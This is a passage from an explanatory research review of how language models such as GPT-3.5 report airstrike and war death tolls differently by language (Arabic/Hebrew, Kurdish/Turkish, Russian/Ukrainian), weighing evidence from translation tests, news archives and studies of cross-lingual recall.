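GPT-3.5 never gave an evasive answer in Kurdish, which is suspicious. If such answers are a sign of thin coverage in a language, as Steinert and Kazenwadel think, there should have been many in Kurdish, because it had the least text of the four languages. Perhaps Kurdish media covered all 50 strikes heavily enough to make up for the shortage. Or GPT-3.5 may have identified only that the question was about deaths in an airstrike and produced a plausible number.

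Tests from the same year show how weak gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in the airstrike study, was in Kurdish. In *ChatGPT MT*, Robinson, Ogayo and colleagues (2023) had it translate about 1,000 sentences from English into each of 203 languages. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one in its sequences of letters and words, where 100 is a perfect match. Adelani and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sort sentences into seven topics, such as geography and entertainment.

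| Language | Translation by GPT-3.5 (chrF) | Translation by Google Translate (chrF) | Sentences GPT-3.5 sorted correctly | Sentences GPT-4 sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurmanji | 25.3 | 40.0 | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Hebrew | 51.2 | 61.2 | 60.5% | 73.3% |
| Arabic | 53.8 | 62.6 | 68.4% | 77.6% |

In a smaller test, Robinson and colleagues measured a score of about 58 for Turkish. Scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, because some languages are harder to match letter for letter. Comparing GPT-3.5 with Google Translate on the same sentences helps with this problem. GPT-3.5 reached more than 80% of Google's score in Hebrew and Arabic but only 63% in Kurmanji.

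The low sorting score doesn't mean the Kurmanji sentences were unusually difficult. Adelani and colleagues also trained XLM-R, a much smaller language model, on about 700 labelled Kurmanji examples, and it sorted 82% of the sentences correctly.

Because GPT-3.5 also served as the translator, the risk of faulty questions was greater in Kurdish than in Hebrew. The answers were at risk too, since a denial of the attack in awkward Kurdish might have been lost in the translation back into English. The researchers used Google to translate news articles for a later part of the study, and using it for the Kurdish questions too would have reduced the problem. They thank three native speakers for checking translations across the four languages.

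GPT-3.5 had much more trouble with Kurdish than with the other three languages in these tests, but that doesn't prove the Kurdish tolls were guesses. Translating and sorting sentences are different tasks from recalling an airstrike, and a model that writes clumsy Kurdish may still connect a date and a place name with the right report.

### Kurdish in later models

Later models improved unevenly. When Robinson and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 five example translations, GPT-3.5 scored 27.4 in Kurmanji and GPT-4 scored 34.3. But in the sorting test, GPT-4 gained only about four points in Kurmanji, compared with 13 in Hebrew.

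Small models that anyone can download also had trouble. *Enhancing Small Language Models for Cross-Lingual Generalized Zero-Shot Classification* (2025) used the same collection of sentences and found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B sorted 20% correctly in Kurmanji and 46% in Korean. The scores for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini were 43% and 74%. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) still classed Kurdish as a low-resource language, with under 300 million tokens of text in Kurmanji. Two common multilingual benchmarks, Global MMLU and GlobalPIQA, leave out Kurmanji, which makes progress harder to track. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, so the low scores shouldn't be applied to them.

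A model can also fail to use what it learned in one language when it works in another that it handles less well. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same small model play games against each other in different languages. In Nim, which has a known winning strategy, two of the three models mentioned the strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew, and most of the remaining mentions came from games in which the model had slipped into the Latin alphabet while reasoning. The models had learned the strategy but often failed to use it in these languages. The paper didn't test Kurdish, but a model asked in Kurdish could similarly fail to recall an airstrike it had learned about from English or Turkish news.

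### What the Hebrew and Arabic results rule out

Steinert and Kazenwadel doubt that the small amount of Kurdish text explains the gap, because in the other conflict there is more text in Arabic, the targeted group's language, than in the attacker's.

These results count against any explanation in which a shortage of text always has the same effect. Hebrew and Kurdish are each the weaker language of their pair, but GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls and more evasive answers in Hebrew, and higher tolls and no evasive answers in Kurdish. A general tendency to exaggerate in weaker languages would have raised the Hebrew tolls too.

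But the shortage may have had different effects in the two languages, because GPT-3.5 was much better at Hebrew than at Kurdish. It may have been able to detect that it had no information about a strike when asked in Hebrew, but not when asked in Kurdish. The low Hebrew tolls could then reflect what Hebrew media covered, while the high Kurdish ones came from guessing. Both gaps would still match the researchers' prediction, but by coincidence. Such a coincidence is plausible with only two pairs of languages. If each gap were equally likely to go either way, both would match the prediction one time in four.

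The published logs could help show whether GPT-3.5's Kurdish answers drew on real information in Kurdish about the strikes. If they did, the tolls should tend to be higher for strikes where GED, the Uppsala dataset, records more deaths, whereas guesses would be much the same for small and large strikes. The article compares the Arabic tolls with GED but not the Kurdish ones.

An even simpler test would be to ask the model, in all four languages, about invented strikes, using dates and villages for which no source records an attack. If it reported deaths in Kurdish as readily as it did for the real strikes, the lack of evasive answers would be weak evidence about Kurdish news coverage.

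## Where the difference came from: news reports compared with the model's answers

GPT-3.5 may have given lower death tolls in Hebrew and Turkish because text in those languages reports fewer deaths for the same strikes. It may also have made errors of its own that varied by language. To tell these explanations apart, Steinert and Kazenwadel compared the model's answers with the death tolls in press reports of the strikes.

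### Looking up the strikes in a news archive

The researchers used LexisNexis, a large archive of news articles in many languages, including Arabic and Turkish. They found no archive that covers Hebrew or Kurdish, so they could read only the targeted group's press for Gaza and only the attacker's press for Turkey. They did not compare how the two sides reported the same strike.

For each strike, they searched for the word "airstrike" and the name of the place in articles from that day and the next three. They translated the results into English with Google's translator, discarded articles about other conflicts and read the rest. When an article gave a toll, they checked that it belonged to the right strike by comparing details such as the time of day or the victims' identity with GED's description. They left out tolls that combined deaths from several attacks.

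For the Gaza strikes where Arabic news reports gave a death toll, the average reported toll matched the average in GED. GPT-3.5's average answer in Arabic was well above both.

The researchers conclude that inflated Arabic reporting wasn't the main cause. If Arabic newspapers had exaggerated, their tolls should have been higher than GED's, which come largely from international media, but the tolls matched. This doesn't prove that they were right, because the two sources aren't independent. An Arabic newspaper and an international agency may both have taken their number from the same hospital, and by Vesco and colleagues' count, about 76% of all GED entries rest on a single estimate from a trusted source. Still, GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have copied its high numbers from Arabic newspapers, since the articles gave lower ones.

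GPT-3.5 was also trained on social media and blogs, which the researchers didn't search. If Arabic posts gave higher death tolls than Arabic newspapers did, the model could still have copied its higher estimates in Arabic from those posts.

### One Turkish toll for 50 strikes

Only one of the 50 Turkish strikes had a Turkish news report that gave a death toll. That strike, on Sinjar in northern Iraq on 15 August 2018, killed one person according to the report and five according to GED.

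Steinert and Kazenwadel take this as a sign that Turkish media tend not to report deaths from Turkish strikes on Kurdish targets. The search method may also explain part of the result. If the army announced one total for a week of strikes across northern Iraq, the researchers would have discarded it as cumulative, and a search for a village wouldn't find an article that named only the nearest mountain. The result is good evidence that the Turkish press rarely gave tolls for individual strikes, but weaker evidence that it didn't report Kurdish deaths at all.

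The result also makes GPT-3.5's Turkish answers harder to explain. In the preprint, the model gave a death toll in Turkish for at least seven of the ten strikes. If Turkish newspapers printed almost no such tolls, the numbers must have come from other kinds of text, other languages, other attacks or guesswork. So the model probably didn't copy its low Turkish tolls from the Turkish press, just as it didn't copy its high Arabic tolls from the Arabic press.

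### The tone of the Arabic answers

Steinert and Kazenwadel also compared the tone of GPT-3.5's Arabic answers with that of Arabic news. They randomly chose five Gaza strikes from 2011 to 2019 and collected the articles published on the day of each strike or the day after. They then scored English translations of the articles and the model's answers using four word lists, in which words like "killed" are negative and words like "peace" are positive. The model's answers were consistently more negative than the articles.

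The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 may have picked up this tone from social media and blogs. A simpler possible explanation is that the model's answers are shorter. A news article about an airstrike may include many sentences on ceasefire talks and official statements, while a chatbot's short answer consists mostly of deaths, injuries and damage, so the answer could score lower without being any more one-sided. Scoring the model's summaries of the same articles would show how much of the difference comes from length alone. The comparison also includes no Hebrew text, so it can't explain why answers differ between languages.

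### How a strike gets another strike's death toll

To explain the high tolls, Steinert and Kazenwadel propose that GPT-3.5 attached numbers from other events to the strikes in the questions. This could happen as follows:

1. The question contains words like "Israeli", "airstrike" and "killed", which appear in thousands of reports. Only the date and the place identify the strike.
2. If the training data contain few reports of that strike, the date and place have little influence on the model's prediction.
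3. The model then favours a number that often appears near the remaining words, such as the toll of a famous attack or the running total for a whole war.
4. That number is usually too high, because attacks that kill many people get the most coverage.

The answers differ between languages because an attack can be well known in one language and obscure in another. A strike that killed dozens of Palestinians probably generated far more text in Arabic than in Hebrew, so a model that mixes up strikes would tend to pick deadlier ones when asked in Arabic.

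The mistake can produce a large gap even if it is uncommon. The strike on Nuseirat killed two people, and an hour later another strike killed ten people in a house in Rafah. If a model's answers for Nuseirat were "two" 45 times and "ten" five times, they would average 2.8, which is 40% too high.

The idea builds on research into co-occurrence bias. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of words appear in the same document in the Pile, a public collection of training text. They then asked models trained on it to complete simple facts. One of these models, GPT-J, gave London as Tim Mitchell's birthplace, but the correct answer was Detroit. His name appeared with "London" in 246 documents and with "Detroit" in 19. In 38% of its mistakes, GPT-J preferred a word that appeared with the subject more often than the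 correct answer did.

For the rarest facts, this share rose to 95%, but part of that increase is automatic, because almost any wrong answer is more common than a very rare right one. Kang and Choi also found that gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in the airstrike study, did worse on facts whose words rarely appear together. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training data, so they used counts from the Pile instead.

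Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied a closely related error, in which a common fact displaces a rarer one with similar wording. They trained models on artificial statements to control how often each appeared. The error rate rose with the logarithm of the ratio of common to rare statements, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 added about as many errors as going from 10:1 to 50:1.

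The error rate also rose with the logarithm of a measure of how much wording the two statements shared:

L = (length of the shared words + length of the distinguishing words) ÷ (length of the distinguishing words)

Questions about airstrikes score high on this measure. The English question about Nuseirat has 17 words, and only four of them ("August", "21", "2014" and "Nuseirat") distinguish it from a question about a strike on another camp in a different month and year. Measured in words instead of tokens, L is 17 ÷ 4, or about 4. A question about a strike on the same camp earlier that month would differ only in the "21", which raises L to 17.

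A similar problem arises when sources disagree about a single event. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about rare facts for which reliable sources give different answers, and put them to 32 models that could not look anything up. The best model gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions and only one answer to nearly all the remaining questions. Models were more likely to include the less common answer if more documents supported it. So even a model that has learned two death tolls for the right strike may give only the one that appears on more pages.

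These studies make mix-ups between airstrikes plausible, but they don't show that mix-ups caused the gap. Kang and Choi tested names and places rather than numbers. Steinert and Kazenwadel don't report checking whether the wrong tolls matched those of famous attacks, though their published logs would allow it. GPT-3.5's wrong answers about Gaza should cluster around the tolls of well-known attacks if it mixed up strikes, but look similar for every strike if it guessed.

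### Why GPT-3.5 denied some strikes

Steinert and Kazenwadel suggest that if there are too few mentions of a strike in a language, GPT-3.5 can't connect the question to any report and either denies that the strike happened or describes a better-known event.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that models answered trivia questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the question's subject together with its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the internal values adjusted in training), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. The second version did much worse on questions that had originally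 had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents caused the higher accuracy.

Thin news coverage could explain the evasive answers in Turkish, since Turkish reports gave almost no death tolls. However, the researchers counted only reports that gave a toll. A Turkish article saying that jets had hit a village would contradict a denial of the strike, even if it mentioned no deaths. Counting every article about each strike would test the explanation better. For Hebrew, the researchers could only assume that coverage was thin, because they had no archive to check.

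A lack of coverage also doesn't explain why a model denies a strike instead of guessing, since there were no denials in Kurdish. How OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to answer questions in each language probably also affects whether it answers that it doesn't know or makes up a number.

More recent research suggests that a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could fill in the answer when given the original passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when asked about the same facts in other words, and not allowed to reason first, they failed on 25–33%.

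The models tested were almost as likely to store obscure facts as popular ones, but much less likely to recall them. GPT-3.5 was far weaker than those models, and Wikipedia may not mention a strike that killed two people. Even so, a denial in Hebrew doesn't prove that GPT-3.5 had never learned about the strike.

### Why facts can stay in one language

GED relies mostly on international media, so many of these strikes must have appeared in English news. GPT-3.5 could have drawn on those reports when someone asked in Hebrew or Turkish, but models are unreliable at using what they learned in one language to answer in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about topics that had a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, including Hebrew. When Gemini 2.0 Pro answered a question correctly in the article's language, it also answered correctly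 in another language only 65% of the time. It did better when the two languages shared an alphabet.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed a mostly English model through its training and tested it in 12 languages, including Arabic and Turkish. How often a fact appeared in the training data largely determined whether the model could recall it. Some facts that were rare in other languages carried over from English, but these were mostly facts about names, so a death toll may not carry over as easily.

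The failure can occur late in a model's processing. A language model has a series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. According to *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), multilingual models often find the right fact in the middle layers, where they represent its meaning in much the same way in every language. In the last layers, as the model shifts to the language of the question, a wrong answer can replace the right one.

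Recall can also fail at the start if a model doesn't match names between languages. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) links consistent recall to how well a model does this. If GPT-3.5 didn't connect the Hebrew spelling of "Nuseirat" with the Arabic one, it couldn't use Arabic reports to answer a Hebrew question. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that switching between several languages to recall facts before answering can help.

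In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues studied why models separate languages. They trained very small models on invented biographies written in two artificial languages. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The models tended to keep the languages apart when the two were easy to distinguish and when the language itself helped predict the answer.

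Both conditions probably hold for the Gaza strikes. Hebrew and Arabic have different alphabets, and if Arabic text describes many deadly Israeli strikes while Hebrew text describes few, the language helps predict the toll. Turkish and Kurmanji both use the Latin alphabet, so a model should share facts between them more easily. That may be why the Turkish and Kurdish answers used the word "terrorist" almost equally often. But the gap in their death tolls was about as large as for Gaza, so different alphabets can't be the whole explanation.

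The airstrike results differ from a pattern found in newer models. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model knew a fact in one language and was asked about it in another, its answers usually scattered around the same value instead of moving in one direction. The paper estimated that this was true for 90–95% of its questions. For example, a Hindi article described an organisation founded in 1992, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for the founding year in other languages, it gave a range of years around that date. Combining several answers reduced the differences between languages.

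Steinert and Kazenwadel averaged up to 50 answers per strike in each language, and the tolls still differed by about a third, which suggests that GPT-3.5's answers shifted in one direction. But random variation alone can raise an average death toll, because a guess can be too high by dozens but can't go below zero. Suppose a strike killed two people and a model answers 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12. The most common answer is right, but the average is 4. Recalculating the gap from the most common answer for each strike would show how much of it comes from a few high guesses.

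### Which toll is nearer the record

The news comparison suggests that GPT-3.5 overstated Palestinian deaths in both languages, including Hebrew, where its toll was 34% lower than in Arabic. In their introduction, Steinert and Kazenwadel write that the model's tolls in both languages were significantly higher than those in the Arabic media. If so, the Hebrew answers were closer to the record.

However, the article's chart of this comparison includes only the Arabic answers. The claim about Hebrew is plausible if the Arabic answers were much too high. With a gap of 34%, the Hebrew average would exceed the news average only if the Arabic answers were more than about 41% too high. This estimate is rough because the 34% may cover a different set of strikes from the news comparison.

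The GED record may also be too low, as UCDP's coders believed, so Arabic answers only slightly above it could be closer to the true toll than the Hebrew ones. But an undercount wouldn't make the model's number accurate for any particular strike, and if the model gave the toll of another attack, the number could be right only by luck.

The averages leave out evasive answers, so a Hebrew speaker might get a number closer to the record when GPT-3.5 gave one, but would more often get no death toll for the strike.

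The published results don't include enough information to make the same comparison for Turkish and Kurdish. The researchers didn't compare those answers with GED, and one Turkish news report is not enough to serve as a standard.

### The missing reverse test

The study includes only strikes by the state, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 gives higher tolls in the victims' language or gives higher tolls in Arabic and Kurdish for any event.

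Asking about Palestinian attacks on Israelis as well could separate the two effects. Suppose asking in Arabic raises the toll by *a* percentage points for any event, and asking in the victims' language raises it by *v* points. For Israeli strikes, Arabic is the victims' language, so the Arabic toll exceeds the Hebrew one by *a* + *v* = 34 points. For Palestinian attacks on Israelis, the victims' language is Hebrew, so the gap is *a* − *v*. Half the sum of the two gaps gives *a*, and half the difference gives *v*.

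| Arabic toll compared with the Hebrew one for attacks on Israelis | Effect of Arabic itself (*a*) | Effect of the victims' language (*v*) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% lower | 0 points | 34 points |
| The same | 17 points | 17 points |
| 34% higher | 34 points | 0 points |

This assumes that the two effects simply add up and are equally strong in both directions.

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, used this kind of reversal to check a different result. They gave eight models two documents that disagreed about a fact, one in English and one in another language such as Korean, and the models mostly followed the document in the language of the question. At first, the original fact was always in the non-English document, and the models gave it about 56 percentage points more often when asked in that language than when asked in English. After the researchers moved the original fact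 to the English document, the models gave it 45 to 65 points more often when asked in English, so the preference didn't depend on which document held the original fact.

To run the reverse test for airstrikes, researchers would have to choose attacks with similar death tolls and similar amounts of coverage. GED records attacks by Palestinian groups and the PKK, but these are mostly shootings, bombings and rocket fire, and the international press may cover them more heavily than an Israeli or Turkish strike that killed the same number of people. A model would then have more information about them in every language, which could shrink the gap regardless of who the victims were.

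Judging by its answers about 13 dead Turkish captives, GPT-3.5 had clearly learned about them from Turkish text. If that is typical, its estimates of deaths in PKK attacks might well be higher when the question is in Turkish than when it is in Kurdish.

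## Russian and Ukrainian losses: chatbots with web search asked in three languages

GPT-3.5 answered the airstrike questions from memory, whereas *LLMs as information warriors?* (Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested three chatbots with web search on Russia's war in Ukraine. The researchers asked 28 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian in October 2023 and again in May 2024. Two of the questions were about death tolls. The chatbots have changed so much since then that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

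### Questions about Kremlin claims

The three chatbots were Google's Bard (replaced by Gemini before the second round), Microsoft's Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot) and Perplexity, from a smaller company of the same name. The researchers typed every question by hand into a new chat. In each round, they collected one answer to each question from each chatbot in each language, for a total of 504 answers across the rounds.

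The questions were about false claims that the Kremlin often spreads. Most needed only a yes or no, such as whether Ukraine has nuclear weapons or whether it made up the Bucha massacre. For each question, the researchers agreed on a baseline, meaning the answer they would accept as correct. Two coders then marked each chatbot answer as true, partially true, false or "no response". This table gives the share marked true in October 2023 and in May 2024:

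| Chatbot | English | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, then Gemini | 64% → 75% | 96% → 61% | 56% → 25% |
| Bing Chat, then Copilot | 46% → 64% | 64% → 54% | 46% → 57% |
| Perplexity | 61% → 96% | 64% → 89% | 4% → 82% |

Each of the 28 questions accounts for 3.6 percentage points. In May 2024, Gemini matched the baseline on 17 questions in Ukrainian but only seven in Russian. The other two chatbots differed little between those languages, with Perplexity doing better on two more questions in Ukrainian and Copilot on one more in Russian.

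Differences that small could be due to chance, as a companion study shows. In *Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), four people each asked the same chatbots the same 28 questions in October 2023, only in English. Bard's average accuracy was 73%, compared with 64% in the single English run of the three-language audit, and Bing Chat's was 56%, compared with 46%. In the most extreme case, the answers two people got from Bing Chat to the same questions were rated differently for accuracy 53% of the time. Gemini's 36-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is much harder to attribute to chance.

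Perplexity's accuracy in Russian rose from 4% to 82% in seven months, mainly because in 2023 it had struggled to write Russian at all and had given no proper answer to 86% of the questions. Google's chatbot got worse in Russian over the same months, after Google replaced the underlying model. Gemini often answered that nobody could give a definitive response to questions that Bard had answered correctly. Such large changes in opposite directions probably came from the products, not from the Russian-language web. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that false information in Russian data and Kremlin pressure to censor may explain the poor Russian results, but they didn't test either explanation, so the results don't show that Russian media caused the gap.

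Every question also relates to a Kremlin narrative, so the audit can catch a chatbot that repeats Russian falsehoods but is poorly suited to catching one that repeats Ukrainian exaggerations.

### How refusals enter the scores

The *Codebook appendix for "Stochastic lies"* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024) lists refusals, irrelevant answers and answers in the wrong language under "no response". An answer in this category lowers a chatbot's accuracy as much as a false one.

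In May 2024, Copilot didn't respond to a quarter of the English questions. It was right on 18 of the 21 it answered, or 86%, compared with 64% in the table, which includes unanswered questions. In Russian, it was right on 16 of the 23 it answered, or 70%. Leaving out unanswered questions therefore widens Copilot's gap between English and Russian. Gemini still has a large gap too, with 77% of its answers right in Ukrainian and 35% in Russian.

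Perplexity scored 96% in English, the highest score in the audit, and the only question it missed was how many Russian soldiers had died. Neither Perplexity nor Copilot gave a usable answer to that question in English. Gemini answered it but included the Russian version without rebutting it.

The scoring treats all refusals alike, although they aren't equally bad. A chatbot that won't say whether Nazis control Ukraine is withholding a plain fact. Refusing to give a single number for a death toll nobody knows is easier to defend.

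### From 34,000 to 300,000

One question was how many Russian soldiers had been killed between the start of the full-scale invasion in 2022 and August 2023. The researchers accepted any answer from 120,000 to 240,000. In the English-only study, the chatbots' answers ranged from 34,000 to 300,000.

The highest answer was almost nine times the lowest, and everyone asked in English, so language can't explain the difference. However, the range covers all three chatbots, and the article doesn't report how much each one varied. The three-language audit collected one answer per language, compared with 50 in the airstrike study, so its results can't show whether a gap between languages comes from the language or from this kind of variation.

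Both extremes may be real figures that the chatbots mislabeled as total deaths. Mediazona, an independent Russian news outlet, works with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers to keep a list of Russian soldiers whose deaths it has confirmed by name. The list had 39,424 names by December 2023 (Basmat, 2023, *Mediazona confirms identities of over 39,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine*). An answer of 34,000 in October could be an earlier count from that list, reported as the full toll. The 300,000 could be an estimate of casualties rather than deaths.

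The low numbers probably didn't come from Kremlin websites. Russian state-affiliated sources made up less than 1% of the references in Perplexity's answers, while Western media and non-governmental organisations made up around 60%. The article has no comparable figures for Russian-language answers.

### A baseline taken partly from one side

For this question, the researchers took one end of their range from officials in the US, Ukraine's ally, and the other from Ukrainian officials. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell between the two. They acknowledge that there was no consensus on Russian deaths and that this may explain why the chatbots missed the baseline. But they had also required every question to have a clear baseline, and this one hardly did.

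There is reason to think the range was too high. Military experts cited in Fakti.bg's *Russia's secrets laid bare* (2026) believe that Mediazona's list now covers 45% to 55% of all Russian military deaths. If it was equally complete in December 2023, the true toll was then about 72,000 to 88,000, well below the 120,000 that the researchers required for August. The list may have been less complete in December 2023, which would make the true toll higher.

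The upper end, 240,000, may also include wounded soldiers. Its source is an August 2023 article in *The Independent* about Russian casualties. Ukraine's General Staff publishes a running total of Russian losses that includes killed and injured soldiers and stood at 1,639,641 in late November 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000* (2026). If the 240,000 came from an earlier version of that total, the baseline mixed deaths with casualties.

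An answer of 80,000 would have been marked wrong and 240,000 right, although 80,000 may have been much closer to the truth. The range does exclude the Russian government's figure, which was far too low.

The baseline for Ukrainian civilian deaths was "above 9,000". Taken literally, this makes any larger number correct, so a chatbot could fail the question by understating deaths but not by overstating them.

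These problems barely affect the overall scores, since each question counts for only 3.6 points, but they matter for anyone who wants to use the audit as evidence about death tolls.

### How far each side's claims are off

On 21 September 2022, Russia's defence minister announced that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died. The BBC's Russian service replied that it already knew the names of more dead soldiers than that, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Journalists identify at least 12200 names of Russian service members killed* (2023). The same week, Ukraine's defence ministry put Russian deaths at 55,510.

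Radford, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, estimated how far such claims are from the truth. They collected 4,609 claims about losses in the war's first year and grouped them by who had made them. Their statistical model estimates the real losses and, at the same time, a multiplier for each group of sources:

expected claim = estimated losses × multiplier

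A multiplier of 1 means no bias. The results for soldiers' deaths were:

| Who made the claim | Russian soldiers killed | Ukrainian soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Russian sources | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Ukrainian sources | nearly 2 | no clear bias |

The evidence is strongest for Russian sources understating Russian deaths, where the multiplier is very likely between 0.1 and 0.5. For Ukrainian claims about Russian deaths, the interval runs from 1.0 to 3.4, so there may have been little or no exaggeration. Some of the apparent exaggeration could also be a matter of definition, because Radford and colleagues treated Ukraine's total of 55,510 as a claim about deaths. If that total already included the wounded in 2022, it would be too high as a death toll even if Ukraine hadn't exaggerated it.

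The multipliers are relative to the model's own estimates, because nobody had a full count to check the claims against. The model assumes that a source is unbiased unless the data indicate otherwise. When two sides contradict each other, its estimate tends to fall between their claims, and it would miss an error that all sources shared. For September 2022, it estimated 31,532 Russian deaths. Its estimates of deaths by 23 February 2023 were 76,687 Russian soldiers (likely range 38,670 to 139,772), 17,223 Ukrainian soldiers (6,219 to 39,105) and 13,287 Ukrainian civilians (4,081 to 32,399).

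### Both armies' deaths by late 2026

The evidence on Russian deaths improved greatly in November 2026, when hackers gave journalists a database from Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, covering nearly all deaths registered in Russia from 2021 to September 2026. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how reporters checked the records against the list of names, inheritance files, court rulings and earlier official statistics, and concluded that the data were genuine. Rosstat confirmed the cyberattack but denied that protected information had leaked.

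The records contain about 490,000 military deaths. Meduza, another independent Russian outlet, explains in *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) why the true number must be higher. Many soldiers are missing, and their deaths enter the register only when someone finds a body or a court declares them dead. Late registration is rare for deaths from 2022 and 2023 but has become much more common since 2024.

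Meduza and Mediazona estimated the deaths not yet in the register with a method that insurers use for claims that haven't arrived yet. They looked at how long earlier deaths took to reach the register and applied those delays to recent ones. For example, if half of all deaths typically took more than a year to appear, they would double the count for the latest year. They also used more than 160,000 notices that families had posted about missing soldiers, fewer than 10% of whom later turned out to be alive.

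Mediazona puts the joint estimate at around 700,000 deaths by September 2026, and Meduza puts it at more than 720,000. According to Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026), Novaya Gazeta Europe used the same leak to estimate 670,000 deaths, and iStories used it to estimate 611,000, though iStories left out everyone a court had declared dead. Almost all the uncertainty in the joint estimate concerns the last 12 months, according to Fakti.bg's *New Estimate Reveals Scale of Russian Losses* (2026).

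There is no comparable source for Ukraine, which doesn't publish complete figures. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in July 2026 that 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died, according to Outlook India's *The Human Cost Of Putin's Invasion* (2026). The think tank put total Russian casualties at about 1.4 million that month, according to Kyiv Independent's *Almost 283,000 Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine identified by media investigation* (2026). The Ukrainian General Staff's figure of 1.64 million, from four months later, is therefore plausible as a count of casualties, but as a death toll it would be more than twice the highest of these estimates.

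Researchers could also use the leak to grade the chatbots' old answers again. The records include dates of death, and few deaths from 2023 are still missing from the register, so researchers could count Russian deaths up to August 2023 without relying on either government.

### A war's total as a test question

Neither article reports the death tolls that the chatbots gave in each language. Makhortykh and colleagues say only that the chatbots consistently had trouble with the number of Russian dead, and give a few examples, such as the missing English answers. The researchers publicly posted the companion study's materials in the Harvard Dataverse, but that study used only English. The audits therefore don't show whether people asking in Russian got lower death tolls than people asking in Ukrainian.

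Even with those answers, the comparison would be based on one total for the whole war, not on 50 strikes. A chatbot might also give a different total in Russian just because it happened to open a different page.

A cumulative total also keeps growing. In May 2024 the researchers asked how many soldiers had died by August 2023, but a web search would mostly have found newer totals. A chatbot that copied one would be wrong because the figure was for a later date, whichever side's figures it used. The toll of a single strike changes much less after the first few weeks.

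War totals do have advantages. Newspapers in every language report them constantly, so a chatbot is unlikely to deny that the deaths happened or confuse them with another event, as GPT-3.5 did with obscure strikes. The two sides' claims are also so far apart that it would be easy to spot a chatbot repeating one of them. Radford and colleagues' multipliers imply that Ukrainian sources report about six times as many Russian deaths as Russian sources do.

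Like the airstrike study, this one lacked a reverse test, which a question about Ukrainian soldiers would have provided. Russian sources overstate Ukrainian military deaths, so a chatbot that followed the media of each language should give higher tolls in Russian than in Ukrainian for Ukrainian soldiers, but lower tolls in Russian for Russian soldiers.

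## Whether newer models still answer differently by language

OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times since the airstrike study, but the only death-toll comparison on a later model comes from that same study. Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-4 about ten strikes from each conflict. As with GPT-3.5, average tolls were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew and higher in Kurdish than in Turkish, and evasive answers were more common in Hebrew and Turkish.

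### Ten strikes per conflict on GPT-4

GPT-4 gave fewer evasive answers than GPT-3.5, but fewer exact death tolls. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to decline to answer when it has little information, which prevents some invented numbers but leaves more questions unanswered.

This makes the rerun harder to interpret, because a model that often declines to answer leaves fewer strikes to compare. Even ten usable strikes would give only a rough estimate. In the main Gaza test, the gap must have had a standard deviation of about 78 points across strikes. The same spread over ten strikes implies a standard error of about 25 points (78 ÷ √10). A true gap of 34% could easily be measured as 10% or 60%, and a result of 34% would be compatible with no gap.

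The ten strikes in the GPT-4 test were also in the GPT-3.5 test. If Arabic sources happened to cover those strikes unusually heavily, that could explain why both models show the same pattern. Steinert and Kazenwadel call the result tentative and write that further research is needed to determine the size of the effect in GPT-4. Their article gives only the direction of the gap, and the GPT-4 tolls are in a chart in the online appendix.

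Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites only the airstrike study as earlier work on fatalities. Research on newer models has measured other things, such as how strongly they agree with political statements or whether they repeat known falsehoods.

### Twenty statements in 112 languages

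Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with 20 statements about Russia's war in Ukraine, arranged in ten pairs. In one pair, the first statement put substantial responsibility for the war on NATO's expansion and the second put it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores.

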